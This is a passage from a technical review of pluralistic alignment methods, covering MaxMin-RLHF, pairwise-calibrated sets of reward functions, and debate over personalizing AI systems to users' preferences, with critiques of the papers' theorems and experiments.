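With t = 5, this is about 2.5, so on some populations any method gets at most 40% of the best possible average, even with unlimited users. Nash learning, which looks for a model that no permitted rival can beat in head-to-head comparisons, comes close to this limit when t is large, but the distortion of standard RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with t when drift from the starting model is restricted. These are worst cases, and results on real populations may be much better.

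### Putting the worst-off group first

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train one model to protect the group that it serves worst:

maximise over models: (lowest average reward in any group) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The method first sorts users into groups by assigning each user to the reward model that best explains that user's choices, retraining each reward model on its assigned users, and repeating. Then, at each step of reinforcement learning, it finds the group with the lowest reward and updates the language model to raise that group's reward. *MPO* (2025) shows that this max-min rule amounts to training on a weighted sum of rewards with the least favourable weights.

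The paper's main theorem is easy to mistake for a guarantee about this method. It actually concerns ordinary RLHF with a single reward, and gives a minimum for how much a group loses compared with a model trained for that group alone:

loss ≥ C × ε × (1 − η) / β²

Here η is the group's share of the population, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and C combines constants of the model. For the same ε, the minimum loss for a group with 20% of the population is twice that for a group with 60%. The exact form is doubtful, because the steps of the published proof sketch together give the square of ε(1 − η). The theorem doesn't prove that MaxMin-RLHF reaches the best solution or finds the right groups.

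The experiments are encouraging but fairly easy. In one, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones. But the majority didn't care about length and the minority didn't care about tone, so a short, positive review could satisfy both groups.

In a larger test with users simulated by GPT-4, a single reward model's accuracy for the minority fell from 70% with equal groups to 42% when the majority was ten times as large. On one dataset, MaxMin-RLHF's answers beat the starting model's about 56% of the time by the minority's standard, compared with 45% for ordinary RLHF at the ten-to-one ratio. With only 50 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 7 points. The grouping step placed every simulated user correctly after four rounds, though real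 people are less consistent than a model following a fixed instruction.

When groups' preferences really conflict, one model can't fully satisfy them all. In the example of brief and long answers, the best max-min model (ignoring the drift penalty) writes each length half the time, which gives each group 0.55 on average. Two adapters and a router that is right 85% of the time for each group would give each 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 ≈ 0.80. This gain is the best argument for keeping several adapters, and it doesn't depend on evolving them.

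Max-min can also give a tiny group too much power. Suppose 99% of people rate one model 0.90 and the other 1% rate it 0.20. Max-min would prefer a second model that the 99% rate 0.30 and the 1% rate 0.21.

### Matching the split

Halpern and colleagues keep several reward functions, each with a weight, and train a separate model on each. They want the functions to disagree as often as people do. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, functions with 60% of the total weight should prefer A too. A set of functions is ε-pairwise calibrated if:

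average of (share of functions preferring A − share of people preferring A)² ≤ ε

The average is taken over prompts and over pairs of answers from the base model. The method needs no annotator identities, but it needs several people to judge each pair, which again rules out HH-RLHF.

They prove four results:

- **Finding a perfect set is hard.** Unless P = NP, no algorithm can always do it in polynomial time, even for one prompt and with the true percentages known.
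- **A small set is enough.** For any ε, some set of O(1/ε) functions is ε-pairwise calibrated.
- **Extreme functions can go.** At most a fraction 1/(b − 1) of the weight belongs to outliers, for any b ≥ 2. Removing them leaves a set that is (√ε + 1/(b − 1))²-pairwise calibrated.
- **Calibration carries over to new pairs.** With enough comparisons, the error on the training data is close to the true error plus a constant. The constant reflects how few people judged each pair.

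A short calculation shows why the second result holds. Suppose a developer picks k people at random and gives their reward functions equal weight. If a share p of the population prefers A, the expected squared error in estimating p is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 functions, that is at most 0.01, or a typical error of no more than 10 percentage points. EvoPref's archive of 187 adapters would be much larger than necessary for this accuracy if a developer could choose its members to represent people.

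The result about outliers guarantees little when people often disagree with each other. An outlier is a function that disagrees with people more than b times as often as the best single function does, plus a margin of (b + 1)√ε. On MultiPref, the most divided of the four datasets tested, an average of 63% of annotators agreed with the majority, so even the best single function would disagree with people at least 37% of the time. For b = 3, the threshold is then above 100%, and no function can count as an outlier.

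None of the four results guarantees that a practical method will find a good set. Halpern and colleagues use a heuristic that adds one reward model at a time, each trained on the remaining errors. On all four datasets, two to four reward models matched the human percentages better than any single function that picks one answer in each pair. This is a weak comparison, because such a function has a squared error of 0.16 on a 60/40 pair, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can represent the 60% exactly. The advantage of several functions is that each can be used to train a model with a consistent point of view.

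Calibration on pairs also doesn't ensure that people get their first choice. In the earlier example, a set of two functions that copies population 2 is perfectly calibrated for population 1, because every pair splits evenly in both populations. But one function ranks medium answers first and the other ranks long answers first, so neither would train a model to give the brief answers that half of population 1 wants most. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest collecting rankings or best-of-several choices instead.

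### Should every user get what they prefer?

Sorensen and colleagues argue for letting users customise a system within set limits. A model that reflects only one set of values is less useful to everyone who doesn't share them, and the five-country survey suggests that many people don't. Treating disagreement as noise around an average also hides whose preferences the average reflects.

The main objection is that a system that always fits its user may create an echo chamber. Halpern and colleagues keep their sets of reward functions small partly for this reason, so that people share a limited number of viewpoints instead of each having their own. They don't measure the risk, though, and a small set could still create echo chambers if each user only ever talks to one model. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that steering by group can turn a broad category, such as nationality, into a stereotype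 of the people in it.

It is reasonable to treat preferences differently depending on what they affect. Fitting an answer's length and tone to the user does almost no harm to other people. Fitting the facts to the user is much harder to defend, and Sorensen and colleagues propose a framework that separates questions with a verifiable answer from those with several reasonable ones. Contested moral and political questions fall between style and fact. On highly sensitive issues, Halpern and colleagues often prefer a neutral answer or a refusal to an answer that mirrors the population, although they note that neutral wording can itself be biased and that refusing too often makes a system less useful.
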